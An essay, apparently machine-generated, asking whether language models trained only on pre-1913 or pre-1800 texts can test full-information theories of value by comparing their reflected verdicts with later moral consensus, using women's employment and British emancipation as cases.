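# Full-information idealization and later empirical knowledge: can models trained on old texts be given new facts without new values?

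## What is the question, and why does it arise for models trained on old texts?

Some theories in moral philosophy hold that a person's true values are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, which may differ a good deal from their current values. Replacing the current values with the improved ones is called idealization. A full-information account is a theory on which what is good or right depends on what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. For most of the history of these theories, philosophers could debate idealization but had no way to carry it out. Language models trained only on old texts offer a rough way to do so, because such a model starts from the surviving print of a period whose later moral history is on record.

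*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model whose training text stops at 1913. Suppose someone asks it whether a married woman should take paid work when her husband can support her, and tells it to reflect carefully by setting out the considerations on each side and looking for inconsistencies among them before answering. Suppose it answers that she should not.

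Most Americans would now disagree. No national poll goes back to 1913, but Gallup asked nearly this question in 1936. It found that 18% approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her, and 72% disapproved. Approval reached 55% in 1969 and 81% in a 1998 National Opinion Research Center poll, also reported by Gallup. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov found 88% approval.

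The model's answer disagrees with the later consensus, but it is not obvious what went wrong, or whether anything did. The model may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from values that people today reject. Or it may have lacked evidence about what happened to children, marriages and wages once married women took jobs in very large numbers. Most of this had not happened by 1913. Someone who opposed married women's employment because they expected it to ruin children was partly making a prediction, and the theories say that a person's true values do not depend on their mistaken predictions.

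### The "knew more" clause

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains the best-known version of idealization in writing about AI. It proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the better people we hope to be, and then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would do this instead of serving people's stated wishes or following a list of moral principles chosen by its programmers. Philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton had defended full-information accounts long before, without AI in mind.

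Yudkowsky explains each clause with a small story. In the story for "knew more", Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. If Fred knew that, he would ask for box B, so in a sense he already wants box B. In the story for "thought faster", you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but another week of thought would show you a simpler way. In the story for the clause about being more the people we wished we were, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though Fred himself thinks hatred is never a reason to kill. If he had less hatred, the plan would horrify him.

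In the story of the boxes, the new fact changes Fred's choice but not his desire for a diamond. This makes the clause easy to accept, but it also makes the story a poor guide to harder cases. Yudkowsky gives a harder one in the same essay, where Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education rather than a few simple facts, and by the end he would have "rejected so many prevailing beliefs" of his home that today's Fred might not recognize him. Yudkowsky adds that Freds educated along different paths would probably write different AIs. The education that gives Fred his facts also changes who he is, and the story doesn't show how to separate the two processes.

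The case of the married woman seems closer to the second Fred than to the first. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by distance. A short one is a conclusion the person would accept as soon as someone explained it, while a medium one would need "extended education and argument" before it seemed obvious. Support took almost ninety years to rise from 18% to 88%. Gallup found in 1969 that adults in their twenties were more supportive than their elders, so at least part of the change may have come from younger people replacing those who died, rather than from people changing their minds.

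Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to run far enough to discover which practice considered normal today will horrify later generations, as slavery horrifies people now. Nobody can check such an output yet, because those generations have not arrived. Old texts let the extrapolation start at an earlier date, such as 1913, so its output can be checked against the views of generations that came later.

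### Period models and backtests

A period model is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date, the cutoff. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, which gave such models their other common name, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed building them to test methods on the past. The idea comes from finance, where analysts test a trading strategy on old prices before risking money on it. Evans's first example is forecasting. Researchers would train a model on text up to 2019, add techniques meant to make it a good forecaster, ask it about the years up to 2024, and score its forecasts against what happened. His second example is invention. Researchers would train a model on text up to 1989 and see whether it can arrive at the web, quantum computing or behavioral economics, ideas now known to be good. Evans also imagines conversation with the past for its own sake,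 but he does not propose a test of moral reflection. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford later trained a larger model on text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), they adopted Evans's term and took up his interest in forecasts and inventions.

Training a model from scratch on old texts is expensive, but a current model told to answer as if it were 1913 would still have hindsight. Luo and colleagues point out that a modern model was trained on accounts of how things turned out, so any foresight it shows could be memory. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) examines whether prompting or further training can get a modern model to simulate an older period. It suggests that making a model forget would probably be no easier than starting over, because the model would have to forget a whole social context. Hindsight is at least as serious a problem for a moral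 test. If a modern model argues from Edwardian premises to the present consensus, that shows very little, because the consensus was already in its training data.

The moral version of a backtest is easy enough to describe. Pick a question on which opinion at the cutoff was hostile or divided and on which a later consensus exists. Put it to the period model, have the model reflect by some fixed procedure, and compare the result with the later consensus. If careful reflection tends to carry the model toward what people came to think, that is some evidence that idealization tracks moral progress, and some reason to trust it when it starts from the present. (Only some. What happened in 2020 is the right answer to a forecasting question about 2020, whereas a later consensus is a stand-in for the right answer to a moral question, and people have agreed on bad things before.)

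A second difference from forecasting causes more trouble: in a moral backtest, no date separates the new facts from the new values. Evans suggests that the interesting test of the 2019 model is whether it could predict the next months of the pandemic once evidence had begun to accumulate. Giving a forecaster later facts is harmless if the dates are right. A tester can supply everything written up to June and ask about December, because nothing written by then contains December's death toll. But the decades that produced the evidence about married women's work also produced the new attitudes to it, often in the same books.

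### The dilemma

If the tester withholds everything after 1913, the test is fairly clean, but it does not apply the theory. The theory is about what someone would want if they knew more, and this model knows exactly as much as before. Similarly, if Fred spent another week thinking about the two boxes with both lids shut and still asked for box A, this would not show that box A is what he really wants.

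If the tester instead supplies the later facts, the test resembles the theory, but the sources of those facts can also convey values. A history of women's employment written in 1975 will contain wage data and, very likely, its author's opinion that keeping women out was unjust. Even a bare list of findings reflects somebody's view of which findings matter. A model that reads such material and then approves of the married woman's job may be responding to the evidence, or it may have picked up the opinion.

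If the model is tested without the later facts, a success would be impressive because the model would have reached the later view by reflection alone. A failure would tell us little about idealization, since the theory makes no predictions about uninformed agents. When the model is given the facts, a failure is more informative, because the model did not reach the later view even with the evidence and any values that came with it, though a weak model might fail because it reasons poorly. Most people would hope for a success with the facts supplied, but that result is the hardest to interpret, since those values could have produced it.

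One way to avoid this problem would be to ask only questions that no later fact bears on, but such questions are hard to pick out. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) put twelve moral questions to the pre-1931 model, including the one about the married woman's job, and deliberately screened out questions of fact. It dropped a poll question on whether smoking causes lung cancer, because changing answers to it reflect epidemiology rather than morality. But a moral question can pass this screen and still get an answer that depends on facts. Asked about spanking a child who misbehaves, the model called it "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", which is a claim about the effects of spanking that later research could bear on. The death penalty question also passed the screen, but the model's reason there, that murder is too dreadful a crime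 to punish too severely, involves no prediction.

### Three ways for a verdict to change

Let J(m, F, r) be the verdict that model m gives on a moral question when it is given the facts F and reflects by procedure r. ∅ means no added facts, and r₀ means answering immediately. Because a model does not always give the same verdict twice, J is best read as the percentage of runs in which the model approves. Yakura and colleagues sampled each question 25 times for this reason, and the verdicts were mixed on two of the twelve questions, euthanasia and the physical discipline of children. Their procedure is close to r₀. The model gives a one-word judgment and then a reason of at most twelve words, so the reason cannot have helped to produce the judgment.

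*Better reasoning* changes r and nothing else. Without learning any new facts, the 1913 model might notice that it approves of widows and unmarried women earning wages, and that its objections to wives doing so also apply to these women. But not every procedure that looks like reasoning counts as better reasoning. Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Archimedes's Chronophone* imagines a telephone to ancient Syracuse that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. A caller who argues skillfully for twenty-first-century political views is defending what their own era believes, so Archimedes hears a skillful defense of the privileges of wealthy male landowners. Similarly, if r amounts to "make the best case for your view", the 1913 model will make the best case for the views it learned from its period.

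*New facts* change F but not what the model values or how much it values each thing, as in the example of Fred and the diamond. If a model opposed the married woman's job only because it predicted that her children would suffer, learning how such children fared can change its verdict without changing its values concerning children.

*New values* change m into an altered model, m*. The model starts to care about something, such as a wife's independence as a good in itself, or cares about it more than before. Its verdict could then change even though it has learned nothing about the world and its reasoning has not improved.

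In actual people the three are hard to separate. Gallup reports that some of the Americans who approved in 1969 pointed to effects, such as the interest and extra money that a job brings, while others simply said that a woman had a right to work. YouGov recounts that in a 1946 poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans thought a firm that had to cut staff should dismiss a more efficient married woman before a less efficient married man. The question described the woman as better at the job, so ignorance of women's abilities cannot explain the answer. That looks like a difference in values, although a respondent might also have believed, as a matter of fact, that only the man's family would go hungry.

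With a model one can at least write down what would have to be measured. The percentages below are invented.

| Condition | Verdict | Runs that approve |
|---|---|---|
| Period model, answering straight off | J(m, ∅, r₀) | 10% |
| The same model after careful reflection | J(m, ∅, r) | 20% |
| The same model, reflecting with later facts | J(m, F, r) | 45% |
| Altered model, reflecting with later facts | J(m*, F, r) | 80% |

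On these numbers, reasoning accounts for 10 points of the change, facts for 25 and values for 35. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since good reasoning may help a model more when it has facts to reason about. A full-information account covers the first two changes, but the third comes from persuading the model to adopt different values.

A tester may never see the third row. Supplying F by further training changes the model's parameters, so the model that answers afterwards is no longer strictly m and may be m*. Putting the facts in the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, but if the passage also conveys an attitude, that attitude can still influence the answer. In either case, the tester sees a rise from 20% to 80%, and would see the same rise whether the facts caused all of it or none of it.

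## Do the theories themselves demand facts that nobody yet had?

Withholding later facts from a model prevents later values from coming in with them. Whether the test is fair depends on the theory of idealization being tested. Some theories require knowledge that nobody had at the cutoff, while others require only what a diligent person of the time could have found out.

Suppose a period model with a cutoff of 1800 is asked whether one person may own another. It might answer, as many comfortable readers in Bristol or Charleston would have, that slavery is ancient and lawful, that Africans live contentedly under decent masters and could not support themselves in freedom, and that the sugar colonies would collapse without them. A reader in 1800 could have checked some of this against the 1789 autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, which describes the hold of a slave ship from the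 inside. Other parts could not be checked until people could see how freed people lived after the British emancipation of the 1830s.

### All the facts, or the facts available

Roderick Firth's theory demands the most knowledge. His "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) analyzes ethical statements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. Roughly, slavery is wrong if such an observer would disapprove of it. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and is "omnipercipient", able to picture them all as vividly as if perceiving them. The observer also has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion for or against the particular people involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth limited the omniscience to non-ethical facts to avoid circularity. If the observer already knew that slavery was wrong, the theory would define wrongness as whatever people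 disapprove of when they know what is wrong.

No period model can test Firth's account, because even with two centuries of extra findings it would be far from omniscient. The model's starting values mostly don't matter either, because Firth's observer is not an improved version of any particular person. They could matter only through Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise "normal". A normal person of 1800 and a normal person of today might react differently to the same complete set of facts, and it isn't obvious which of them to consult.

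Another worry is that nobody could know how an omniscient being would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that other moral theories face the same difficulty and that people often do know such reactions. The second claim is plausible when the known facts already strongly favor one verdict, but less plausible when the verdict rests on a guess about what would happen after emancipation.

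Richard Brandt asked for much less. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, cognitive psychotherapy, his name for repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant available information. Brandt's definition of "available", which Velleman (1988) quotes, covers the propositions that the science of the agent's day accepts, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence justifies, and the principles of logic. Brandt counted people's testimony about themselves as such evidence, and he applied the same test of facts and logic to whole moral systems. The process could not use evaluative language, the speaker's prestige, rewards, punishments, or artificially induced feelings. A slaveholder undergoing it would hear what happened on plantations, but not that it was an outrage.

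Rosati (1995) points out that Brandt's account is not quite a full-information account, since it requires only available information, and thinks that fairly obvious objections push him toward requiring full information. One such objection might involve a feverish patient in 1800 who asked a doctor to bleed him, as the medicine of the day recommended. His desire could have survived all of Brandt's procedure, and the bleeding would still have been bad for him. Murphy (1999) likewise contrasts Brandt, who requires only "established facts", with Peter Railton, who requires full information.

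Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, begins with an actual person, A, and gives him "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information, about both facts and laws (including psychological laws), concerning his own constitution, capacities, circumstances and history. This idealized person, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

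Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton's theory is based on what Lonnie-Plus would advise Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the two may need different things. For example, Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information for himself, since he already has all of it, but he might well want Lonnie to have more.

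So far, this defines what is good for a person, not what is morally right. A slaveholder's A+ might advise him to keep his plantation, and Railton accepts that some people's good may include things that others find repulsive. He defines the morally right course separately, as the one that would be rationally approved, under full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. The interests of the enslaved therefore weigh as much as the owner's before any facts are added, because the definition already includes equality as a value. A tester who asks the 1800 model for its own verdict has not applied this definition. The tester could tell the model to count everyone equally, but that would write into the prompt a value that many readers in 1800 rejected.

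The three definitions sort the evidence about slavery as follows.

| Evidence | Firth | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equiano's published autobiography | Required | Required | Required |
| Deaths recorded only in a planter's private ledger | Required | Not required | Required |
| How freed people lived after the 1830s | Required | Not required | Required for what it reveals about 1800 |
| What being enslaved is like | Required, as vividly as if perceived | Required only as far as testimony conveys it | Required, vividly |

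The entry about the 1830s depends on Railton's condition that something is good for a person at a given time only if the facts that make it good exist at that time. In 1800, enslaved people already had the ability to farm, trade and raise families in freedom, and emancipation later revealed it. That their descendants would have antibiotics has no bearing on whether anyone should have freed them. This suggests a rule for choosing F, the facts that the tester supplies. F should include later findings that show what was already true at the cutoff, including what would have happened under different laws, but not findings that only record how the world changed afterwards.

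The 1800 model without later facts therefore does not test Railton's account. If it still defends slavery after careful reflection, Railton can answer that it was wrong about the consequences of freedom, as uninformed people often are. Adding everything discovered since 1800 would bring the model nearer to A+, but not all the way, because people today lack full information too.

On Brandt's account, the same model is a test case, and the tester doesn't have to leave F empty. Equiano's book can go into the prompt without leakage because it came out before the cutoff. The book may have been in the training data, but Brandt wants the information vividly in mind, which is different from having read it once. If the model still defends slavery, its ignorance of later events doesn't excuse the result. Unless the model reasons badly, the result counts against the method, since careful reflection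 on the evidence of 1800 did not lead to the later consensus. Brandt could accept this and say that a rational desire is always relative to the evidence of its day, but then nobody should expect the method to produce moral views ahead of their time.

Brandt's version is also closer to how people would use idealization now. Anyone who idealizes human values in 2026 has only the evidence available in 2026. A test that gives the 1800 model two centuries of later findings gives the method an advantage its users will lack, unless the machine that does the idealizing can also discover a great deal that people don't know, as Yudkowsky assumes in his proposal.

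### Reasoning without new facts

A theory could idealize a person's reasoning without idealizing their information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) separates conditions on information from conditions on consistency, such as the requirement that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefer a to c. A theory with only consistency conditions doesn't require later facts. The tester compares the model's immediate answer, J(m, ∅, r₀), with its answer after reflection, J(m, ∅, r), without giving it new information.

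Slavery is an obvious case. In 1775 Samuel Johnson asked why the loudest yelps for liberty came from "the drivers of negroes". An American who believed both that all men are created equal and that he could buy and sell some of them did not need later research to see that these beliefs conflicted.

Noticing the conflict between the two beliefs does not settle which one to give up. In 1848 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun attacked the claim of equality and continued to defend slavery. A reader could also keep both beliefs by saying that Africans lacked the capacities on which equality rests. A theory that idealizes only reasoning cannot correct this false factual claim, but any theory with an information condition can, if the necessary evidence counts as information. So even the purest test of reasoning is likely to involve questions of fact, and its failures will be hard to interpret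 for the same reason as before.

### What could the informed self tell a reader in 1800?

Railton lets A+ want things for A without asking how A would come to want them. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Shemmer argues that A+ can reasonably recommend much less than this suggests.

Suppose A is about to drink a glass of petrol, believing that it is gin. A+, the fully informed version of A, would like A to lose the desire to drink it. But if A learns nothing new, A+ is wishing for the desire to vanish for no reason that A could recognize. If A+ instead imagines that A knows everything, A has turned into A+, and the theory can no longer distinguish what is good for A from what is good for A+. Shemmer's solution is that A+ may recommend only desires that A could rationally adopt on learning of the recommendation. A, or at least someone A has good reason to trust,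 must be able to understand the justification. The petrol case easily meets this condition, since someone could test the glass and A already wants to live.

Other advice fails. A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, while A+ has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla gave A+ a new preference but did not show that vanilla serves anything A already wanted, so in Shemmer's view A+ cannot justify recommending it. A+ also cannot appeal to an experience that nobody else could check, such as a claim that mangoes produce exactly the delight that A once got from something else. And A+'s preferences keep changing as he has new experiences, so advice based on them would never settle what is good for A. Advice can therefore rest only on A's existing stable desires and those he has good reason to acquire, combined with information that is publicly available at least in principle.

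The words "in principle" make this standard wider than Brandt's. The private ledger qualifies, and so might a reliable report from the 1840s. If the reader in 1800 opposes emancipation because he thinks freed people would starve, figures on harvests and births in free villages bear on something he already cares about, so his informed self can use them. If he doesn't care whether Africans starve, the figures give him no reason to change his mind. Someone could tell him that he would feel differently after living among Africans, but Shemmer rules out that kind of advice.

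The reader would also need some reason to believe the report. A message about the 1840s that arrived in 1800 would look like a hoax or a work of fiction, and a period model given one in its prompt is in much the same position as that reader. A tester may therefore need to include evidence that the report is genuine. The alternative is to present the findings as though someone had made them before the cutoff, but this is false and could distort the answer in other ways.

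Shemmer himself thinks that the restricted theory conflicts with what most people believe about well-being. He imagines a man who deeply hates homosexuals, and whose informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man, comes to respect homosexuals and wants to move to San Francisco. To the unreformed man, his informed self seems bewitched or out of his mind, so the informed self cannot reasonably recommend the change to him. Yet most people would say that the man would be better off if he changed. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or the intuition.

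The result is even harder to accept in the slaveholder's case, because his contempt for Africans also affects whom he believes, and he can protect his views by treating Equiano as a liar. Shemmer speaks of people whom A has *good reason* to trust, and a tester might insist that the slaveholder had good reason to trust Equiano. But readers in 1800 and readers today would disagree about whose word deserves belief, and that disagreement is partly about values.

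### Can a text supply an experience?

Equiano's readers learned that the air in the hold was foul and that people died there, but not what it was like to lie there, at least not in the way Equiano knew it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable, mainly because of this kind of knowledge. To choose between two lives with full information, a person would have to know what each is like for someone living it.

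Sobel considers several ways for the informed self to get this knowledge. On the *report model*, it learns about lives through descriptions. But even a long description may not convey what a life is like to someone who has never felt anything similar. The informed self could instead live the lives one after another, but then remembering earlier lives would change its experience of later ones. Part of living an Amish life, for example, is not having tried the alternatives, so someone who remembered ten other lives could not experience it that way. The *amnesia model* is meant to avoid this problem by having the informed self forget each life before living the next, then recover all the memories together at the end. Sobel doubts that a person could absorb so many memories at once and still compare the lives sensibly.

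Rosati raises a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Someone who chooses between licorice and peach ice cream remains the same person whichever she eats. But someone who chooses between a life of attending closely to other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would remain to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

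A language model can learn about lives only from reports, but a tester could still copy part of the amnesia model by giving the period model each life story in a fresh conversation, recording its judgment, and bringing the judgments together at the end. This would keep each story from affecting the model's judgment of the next.

How much this matters depends on what the verdict requires. Frederick Douglass wrote in his 1845 autobiography that he was astonished that people took slaves' singing as evidence of happiness. He explained that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, which a reader can grasp without having been a slave. But Harriet Jacobs, who published her story in 1861 to convince people in the free states of what slavery really was, wrote in the preface that no one could realize how foul it was without experiencing it.

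Jacobs was surely right about that, but the reader in 1800 only needs to know that slavery was very bad for the people enslaved, not exactly how bad, and testimony can establish this if he believes it. Sobel's problem is more serious for close comparisons, such as whether a particular person would do better as a monk or a musician. Where testimony falls short, later texts don't obviously help. Equiano's book was in print before 1800, and a twentieth-century history cannot convey what the hold of a slave ship was like any more directly than he could.

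### Why should anyone listen to the informed self?

When told that he would free his slaves if he knew everything about slavery, the slaveholder may reply that the man who knew all that would be a different person.

Rosati makes a version of this reply. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the informed self may care about different things. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self needs an empathy that she lacks. Once it has that empathy, it will want her to be kinder. But this may move her no more than a chocolate-loving double's wish that she order pie would move a person who hates chocolate.

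Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories draw their appeal from two intuitions that no single theory can satisfy together. Roughly, these are that what is good for me should be able to attract me, and that I am a better judge of it when I know more. Each addition to the informed self's knowledge makes it a better judge, but may well also make it less like the person it advises.

Rosati herself allows, as Shemmer notes, that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us seek it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers her by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. A slaveholder who prides himself on being a humane master has an ideal that his informed self can appeal to, even if he feels little sympathy for the people he owns. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments concern accounts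 that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required only what she is capable of knowing might avoid them.

Fumagalli similarly defends theories on which people are well off when they get what they would prefer given accurate information and careful judgment, but he dismisses the version that requires complete information and unlimited cognitive powers as "extreme (and untenable)". He argues that information comes in degrees and that how much a person needs can vary with the choice. This helps a backtest, which can never supply all the facts, but the tester must still decide how much information is enough. Critics whom Fumagalli cites call even the idea of complete information inescapably normative. The choice of F then depends partly on the tester's own values.

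Zhuang (2025) is less hopeful in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. He imagines David, who is alone and miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If idealized David wants him to go because David already loves music, the value of going depends on David's present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If idealized David loves music only because he was idealized, it is unclear why that gives the actual David, who may not care for music, a reason to go. And if nobody can tell what idealized David would want without first knowing what is good for David, the account is circular. A backtest can be circular in the same way if a tester keeps adjusting the procedure until the 1800 model condemns slavery and then calls the result idealization, because the tester has used the right answer to define the method.

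These doubts have less force against Railton's account of moral rightness than against his account of a person's good. He holds that a person may be morally obliged to be more generous even if generosity serves none of their ends or interests. Likewise, on his account slavery can be wrong whether or not the slaveholder would ever be moved to give it up. Rosati and Loeb threaten the claim that condemning slavery expresses the slaveholder's own true values. Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a claim of that kind, because it extrapolates from what people themselves wish for.

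David Enoch has asked why theories that base value on desire should idealize desires at all. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If it did, improving the watch would be pointless. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing, so that their desires respond to the option itself and not to a mistaken picture of it. This seems a good answer, and it comes from someone who had earlier called full-information accounts unworkable. But Enoch's analogy raises a difficulty for backtests, which treat the later consensus as the correct answer. If informed desires themselves settle what is good, a mismatch between the informed model and the later consensus does not show which is wrong, because the public may have been uninformed. Sobel also compares idealization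 to a careful tasting of ice cream flavors, run double-blind so that nobody can steer it toward a favorite, whereas the testers in a moral backtest know from the beginning which answer they hope to see.

### When facts change what a person ultimately wants

Railton's full-information account may allow for changes in basic values, though so far it has seemed natural to say that such accounts cover only changes in belief. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) assumes that A+ must share A's ultimate ends, because Railton adds only information and skill in choosing means. In the comments, a reader objects that a large amount of new information could alter those ends, and the blogger reports that Railton had said much the same when asked.

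The author is not persuaded. If learning all the facts about snails caused people to want to count blades of grass, the facts would explain the new desire without justifying it, and it is hard to see why anyone should respect it. The commenter suggests that Railton could accept that counting grass would be in people's interest if human psychology really worked that way, and there is little reason to think it does.

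Suppose the 1800 model is given mortality figures and court records with no evaluative words in them, and comes to value the welfare of enslaved people for its own sake. If facts may change ultimate ends, this is idealization working as Railton intends, even though the model's values have changed and it is now the altered model m*. Only values acquired in some other way, such as from an author's tone or by copying later opinion, would invalidate the result. If ultimate ends must stay fixed, the same change disqualifies the result. A tester has to choose between these readings before running the test, because the same output counts as a success on one and a failure of control on the other.

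Railton saw part of the difficulty. In a footnote, he warns that giving people the information and abilities needed to reveal their real interests may disturb the psychology under study, much as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for this, but does not supply one. In another footnote, he suggests that a large change of belief could consist of many small ones, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, provided that their order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Yudkowsky raises the same doubt about Freds who take different educational paths. Someone could investigate this directly by giving copies of a period model the same facts about slavery in different orders. If the copies reached different verdicts, there would be no single answer to what the reader in 1800 would have wanted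 had he known more.

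## How far did past moral change follow new evidence?

Later facts can bring the reader of 1800 closer to the later consensus only if those facts support it. Britain condemned slavery before anyone had seen the results of abolition, and when the results arrived, abolitionists and slaveholders both cited them. People who find slavery monstrous tend to assume instead that abolition went well and that its good results changed minds. Because both sides cited the results, a tester can't assume that F, the set of facts supplied to a period model, will move the model's views in one direction.

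Slavery and the biology of race are worth examining in detail because both moral debates included a factual prediction that someone eventually checked.

### What people expected from emancipation

In 1833 Parliament passed an Act that freed about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, on August 1, 1834. The majority had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices", and the owners received £20 million in compensation. Apprenticeship was due to last until 1840 but ended on August 1, 1838, after a second campaign. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, had presented the plan as a "mighty experiment". Gabriel (2023), in the introduction to *Jubilee's Experiment*, takes the phrase fairly literally, saying that politicians wanted a trial under controlled conditions that would be judged a success or a failure.

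Abolitionists commonly predicted that free workers would produce more than slaves. The Westminster Review's *British Philanthropy and Jamaica Distress* (1853), an article largely on their side, recalls their claim that "wages would beat the whip". Defenders of slavery predicted riots, revenge and idleness.

Haiti and Sierra Leone had already provided some evidence. Haiti had been the largest sugar exporter of the eighteenth century. After its slaves freed themselves in a revolution, its population grew but it almost stopped exporting sugar. Sierra Leone, where a community of free black settlers began in 1787, had also failed commercially. Abolitionists blamed war and bad luck, and Stanley held that Haiti "had proved nothing at all". Seymour Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment* (2002) is a history of the whole episode, and Marques (2003) reviews the book at length in *Seymour Drescher, The Mighty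 Experiment*.

Population figures from the 1820s supported the abolitionists' case better. Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807. Without new captives, most slave populations in the British Caribbean shrank, while the slave population of the United States, which had banned the trade at about the same time, grew. Abolitionists concluded that the planters were starving people and working them to death. A model with a cutoff of 1800 would lack these figures, and they are the kind of later fact that Railton's account requires, since they show how people on the plantations were already living in 1800. They also support the later consensus under almost any values that give some weight to the lives of slaves.

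How firmly abolitionists believed their own prediction about sugar is less clear. Guelzo, in *Free to Do What?*, another review of Drescher's book, describes emancipation as an attempt to prove Adam Smith right about the superiority of free labor. Marques takes the same book to show that many abolitionists doubted it. Their leaders resisted calls to free everyone quickly, and Parliament would hardly have insisted on apprenticeship if it had trusted wages to do the job. (Marques is less persuaded when Drescher treats the silence of economists as doubt. In 1788 some of the farming press declined to answer an economic defense of slavery because answering it would have insulted their readers' intelligence.)

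The failure of the prediction about sugar mostly did not change abolitionists' minds about slavery itself. This is what we would expect if Marques is right that the prediction was more a way to win votes than their reason for opposing slavery.

### What happened to the sugar and the people

Events quickly disproved the prediction of revenge. The governor of Jamaica, Sir Lionel Smith, wrote on August 13, 1838, that the whole laboring population had celebrated its freedom without a single case of drunkenness.

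Sugar was different. The Westminster Review compared Britain's imports from its sugar colonies in the last three years of apprenticeship with those in the three years ending in 1851.

| Yearly average, in hundredweight | 1836–1838 | 1849–1851 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 1,003,840 | 612,109 | −39% |
| All other sugar colonies | 3,019,501 | 3,191,949 | +6% |
| Total | 4,023,341 | 3,804,058 | −5% |

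The total makes emancipation look better for the Caribbean plantations than it was. It includes Mauritius, in the Indian Ocean, where planters had brought in more than 100,000 contract laborers from India by 1852. The comparison also starts during apprenticeship, when output had already fallen slightly. Guelzo reports a fall of more than 35% for the islands after apprenticeship. In Jamaica, where about half of the slaves had lived, rum exports fell by 20% and coffee exports by nearly 70%.

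Contemporaries disagreed bitterly about why the fall happened. The essayist Thomas Carlyle had written that freed Jamaicans preferred sitting among their pumpkins to working. The Westminster Review answered him with yearly export figures. Jamaica's sugar exports dropped from over a million hundredweight in 1838 to 795,000 in 1839 and just over 500,000 in 1840. Over the next twelve years they averaged more than 600,000, despite drought, cholera and the loss of tariff protection. If freedom were making people steadily idler, output should have kept falling.

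The article blames the planters for those first two years. Many gave their workers eviction notices and then demanded high rents, hoping to force them to accept low wages. Some charged separate rent for every family member and deducted it from the worker's pay, and the governor reported cases where the rent exceeded the wages. One magistrate blamed planters in almost nine out of ten cases. But Jamaica's planters had been failing long before this. Creditors forced the sale of 177 estates there in the twenty years before 1792, and owners abandoned another 65 in the five or six years before 1807, so some of the later collapse might have happened anyway.

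Emmer, in *The Big Disappointment*, rejects this as a general explanation. Emmer argues that recent research on plantation records shows planters were efficient managers who offered higher wages and still could not get enough workers. Freed people who could obtain land needed little cash, so higher pay could even reduce the hours they worked. On crowded islands with no spare land, plantations often did well. Emmer finds only "one or two" evictions in Guiana but accepts that some took place in Jamaica. The two accounts are therefore closer than they first appear, because in Jamaica, at least, planters seem to have pushed people off the estates and the chance of a farm also drew them away.

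There is less evidence about how freed people lived than about sugar, because planters counted it more carefully than they counted former slaves. Emmer concludes that freedom brought a lower standard of living, shorter lives and less schooling. But he also says in the same article that historians have no birth rates, death rates or income records for freed people, so the conclusion about shorter lives can only be an inference. Head counts suggest otherwise. The number of slaves in Jamaica fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to about 311,000 in 1834. The island's censuses counted about 377,000 inhabitants of every color in 1844 and about 441,000 in 1861, even though cholera had killed tens of thousands in between and immigration was modest. Whatever else happened to them, freed people did not starve, contrary to what the comfortable reader of 1800 had expected.

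The black farmers were not idle either. The Westminster Review quotes a traveler named Day, who wanted to stop them from buying land. He complained that the black farmer "cultivates it very carefully", lives on less than half of what he grows, and slowly hems in the large plantations.

### One set of results, two conclusions

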